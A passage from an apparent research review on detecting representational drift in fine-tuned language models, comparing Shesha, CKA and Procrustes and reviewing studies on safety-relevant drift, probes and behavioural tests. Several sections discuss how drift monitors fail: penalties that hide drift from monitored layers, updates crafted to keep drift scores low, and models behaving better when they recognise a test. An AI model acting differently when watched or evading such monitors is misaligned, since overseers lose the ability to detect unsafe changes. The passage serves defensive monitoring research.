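In these units, the drift measured by Shesha is only about a sixth larger than that measured by CKA, instead of twice as large. The gap is wider for the two Llama pairs, where the average drift was 34.0% under Shesha and 6.5% under CKA, corresponding to noise levels of 0.19 and 0.09. Instruction tuning apparently changed the order of many distances in these models but barely affected the differences that dominate CKA.

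One of the 23 pairs, Pythia-1B and Pythia-1B-deduped, doesn't belong because both are base models, trained on different versions of the same text collection. Their drift under Shesha was 10.6%, slightly more than the 10.3% for BLOOM-1.1B and its instruction-tuned version, so we can't tell from the size of the drift what kind of change took place.

### Earlier warnings and false alarms

For the early-warning test, Raju added noise in 51 steps to 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single list of numbers. The alarm threshold for each measure was 5% drift. Shesha reached this threshold before CKA in 19 models (73%) and at the same step in the other seven. On average, Shesha reached it at a noise level of 0.123 and CKA at 0.136, a difference of little more than one step.

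If two measures share a threshold, the one that produces larger numbers crosses it first. The averages over the 26 models show this. The last column gives √(2 − 2 × CKA), the version of CKA that satisfies the triangle inequality, calculated here from the CKA column.

| Noise | Accuracy lost | Shesha | 1 − CKA | Procrustes | √(2 − 2 × CKA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
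| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.076 | 0.134 |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.279 |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.315 | 0.585 |

With thresholds of 0.054 for Shesha, 0.039 for CKA and 0.154 for Procrustes, all three measures would have signalled drift at a noise level of 0.10. With a single threshold of 0.05, Procrustes signals drift at a noise level of 0.04, before accuracy has fallen at all. Raju treats this early signal as a fault in Procrustes, but Shesha's lead over CKA as a strength. Taking the square root moves CKA from last place to first without changing what it can distinguish.

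Raju attributes the oversensitivity of Procrustes to noise that accumulates in weak directions. Procrustes does give these directions more weight than CKA does, but there may also be a simpler cause. In the table, doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the Procrustes score but roughly quadruples Shesha and 1 − CKA. At low noise, a score that grows in proportion to the noise will look inflated compared with one that grows with the square of the noise.

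The paper's false-alarm rates are also inconsistent. Raju altered language models with LoRA, a method that changes a model by adding small matrices to its weights, and counted an alarm as false if accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. In a chart, the rates are 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha. The rate for Procrustes is 44% in both the introduction and the results section, and the results section gives 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. By the results section's figures, Shesha has no advantage over CKA in false alarms.

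Raju also reports a fairer comparison, in which each measure's threshold is set separately so that all have the same false-alarm rate. At a rate of 5%, Shesha detected 90.2% of the damaging changes and Procrustes detected 85.4%. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. Most of the sixfold difference in false alarms therefore came from the choice of threshold.

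The measures also predicted loss of function about equally well. In the embedding models, the rank correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. In 15 language models, it was 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903, in the same order. But more noise both raises drift and lowers accuracy, so any measure that rises with noise will do well on this test. The difficult cases are updates that change a representation a lot without harm, or only slightly but with serious effects. The 23 pairs may include some of these, but Raju didn't test whether those models had lost function.

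Raju also uses Shesha to predict which models are easy to steer. This version correlates a model's distance table with one built from the correct labels. To measure steering success, Raju trained a probe, moved the embeddings along the probe's weights and recorded how far the probe's accuracy fell. Across 35 to 69 embedding models and three tasks, this version of Shesha correlated with steering success at 0.89 to 0.97. On film reviews, it correlated at 0.96, compared with only 0.10 for the split-half version and 0.98 for a score based on Procrustes alignment. No model generated any text, so the result may not carry over to steering a chatbot.

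### Drift during real fine-tuning

Other studies have measured drift during actual training, and a large drift often accompanies an improvement. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small language models from scratch and then fine-tuned them to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. After each pass through the training data, they computed CKA between the fine-tuned model and its pretrained version. CKA stayed high in the early layers but fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper ones. The largest model scored 65.8 on the task, compared with 44.7 when its pretrained layers stayed frozen.

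Shifts in mean activation are just as ambiguous. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) selects safety examples to mix into fine-tuning data, preferring those where the model's own answer falls furthest short of a refusal. With one safety example per hundred task examples, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of harmful requests after training on this selection, compared with 59.2% for a random selection from the same source. *DataRx* also measures how far the average activation on harmful prompts moved, within the plane of its two main directions. The highest-ranked examples generally moved it further than the lowest-ranked ones. A drift detector based on the size of the shift would therefore be more likely to flag the examples that *DataRx* ranks as most useful for safety.

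A mean shift also does not detect changes that leave the average the same, such as the rotation and the collapse in the four-input example.

One way to separate harmful drift from ordinary learning is to compare drift on harmful and harmless prompts. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and other reasoning, with no harmful content. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. For each layer, they divided 1 − CKA on harmful prompts by 1 − CKA on harmless ones. This ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of the 3B model and at 1.50 in the middle layers of the 7B model.

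The ratio is misleading when both distances are tiny. Suppose an early layer drifts by 0.0002 on harmful prompts and 0.0001 on harmless ones, while a later layer drifts by 0.12 and 0.08. The early layer has the higher ratio (2 against 1.5), but the later layer's extra drift on harmful prompts is 400 times larger. An error of 0.0001 in the early layer's drift on harmful prompts could also change its ratio to 1 or 3. Zhu and colleagues recognise that both distances are near zero in early layers and don't count those layers as safety-specific. Anyone applying the ratio automatically would need to set a minimum drift below which to ignore it.

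Like Raju's percentages, the ratio depends on the scale used to measure distance. It falls from 2.27 to 1.51 when the distance is √(2 − 2 × CKA). The two sets of prompts may also have different finite-sample biases, which taking the ratio doesn't remove.

Zhu and colleagues then penalised movement along a "safety direction", which runs from the average activation for compliance to the average for refusal. In the 3B model, they first applied the penalty only to the seven layers where the ratio peaked. Movement along the direction fell almost to zero in those layers, but the model was still unsafe because later layers continued to move. Extending the penalty to 14 layers brought compliance with harmful requests back to 10.0%. Monitoring only the original seven layers would therefore have missed the drift that kept the model unsafe.

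The layers that change most in fine-tuning are not always the ones that matter most for the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on six datasets for sentiment, question answering and translation. They estimated each connection's importance by replacing its activations with those from an input stripped of the relevant words and measuring the effect. The 400 most important connections were concentrated in a few layers. Disrupting them reduced task performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections. But the layers with the most important connections often differed from those that had changed most, and Li and colleagues describe the relationship as weak. None of the tasks concerned safety, so a layer that was unimportant for translation could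 still matter for refusals.

### What happens to old probes

Zhu and colleagues also trained probes on both the original and fine-tuned models. A probe for whether a request was harmful remained 98% accurate after fine-tuning. The accuracy of a probe for whether the model would refuse fell to that of always guessing the more common outcome. The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but complied with more of the harmful ones. A monitor that checked only the accuracy of the harmfulness probe would not have detected this change.

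They apparently fitted new probes to each model, so this isn't evidence about reusing old ones. Duan's study, described in the previous section, gives more direct evidence. Old probes often deteriorated after fine-tuning but rarely after quantisation. This fits Raju's measurements, in which the heaviest quantisation caused a mean drift of at most 6.2% under Shesha and 4.2% under CKA, far less than instruction tuning did. So drift scores might distinguish risky kinds of update from safe ones.

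These measures are less likely to predict which probe will fail. In Duan's data, whether a probe failed depended on what it detected, but a single drift score per update gives the same warning for every probe.

### Testing behaviour instead

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures drift from a model's answers and reports the smallest change the test can detect. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. One test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to see whether a model would decline chances to expand its own resources or influence. Another AI model classified the answers. Drift is the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers, relative to a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

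Each model took the test twice to show how much two scores from the same model can differ. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about as often as chance would predict. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the change. On this test, this minimum ranged from about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave aligned answers to about 11 for a less consistent one.

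When Kaplan finds no drift, Kaplan also reports a bound on how much the test could have missed. Qwen3.5-9B trained on 75% harmful data scored 1.2 points lower than the model trained on correct advice, and the 90% interval for the difference lay within 3 points of zero. But this model reasons before it answers, and when Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift with reasoning on | Drift with reasoning off | Internal reading |
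|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The last column shows how far the activations moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the movement at 100% harmful data. This share rose steadily even where the answers with reasoning on showed no change, which is the best argument here for examining a model's activations. When a test finds no effect, any limit it places on the size of the effect applies only to the settings tested.

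Kaplan calls the internal readings "sensitive but not specific". Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content. A threshold low enough to detect the harmful content's contribution would therefore also flag a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The readings were informative only when compared with those from a matched harmless fine-tune, which a developer checking someone else's update may not have.

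The readings also varied with the random seed of the training run, by up to about 20% of the full shift for some traits, while resampling the prompts changed them by only 1 to 3%. Error ranges based on prompts alone are therefore too narrow for claims about the effects of a type of training, but they may be enough to test whether one particular model has changed.

Behavioural tests need many answers to detect changes in rare failures. By Kaplan's calculation, distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Kaplan's questions also look like test questions, and a model that recognised them as a test could behave better than usual.

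### What a fair test would include

None of these studies tests drift detectors fairly, but together they contain most of what a fair test needs. Such a test should use updates from real training, in pairs like Kaplan's that differ only in whether the data include harmful content. Some harmless updates should change the representation a lot, as learning a new task does, and some harmful ones should change it very little. A few updates should come from someone trying to keep the drift score low, because penalising drift in the monitored layers has already hidden a problem once by accident.

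"Damage" has to be defined separately for each use. A team that relies on old probes would define it as a loss of AUC or extra mistakes at the existing threshold, while a team worried about behaviour would define it as a change in answers, checked both with reasoning on and with it off. The same update can be harmless to one team and serious for the other, so each team needs its own list of which updates should trigger an alarm.

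Researchers should set a separate threshold for each measure, using harmless updates, so that all the measures have the same false-alarm rate. They should then count how many damaging updates each measure detects in model families that weren't used to set the thresholds. Checking the false-alarm rate takes many harmless updates. If a detector raises no alarm on 20 independent harmless updates, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 independent harmless updates without an alarm. Many noise levels applied to the same few models don't count as independent updates.

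The comparison should also include alternatives that need little compute, such as the size of the change in the weights, the raw distance between old and new activations, and the change in an old probe's scores. If CKA or Shesha doesn't detect drift better than these, there is little reason to monitor it. When a detector finds no drift, the researchers should report the largest damage it could have missed, such as a 0.05 drop in a probe's AUC, along with the prompts, layers and reasoning settings they used.
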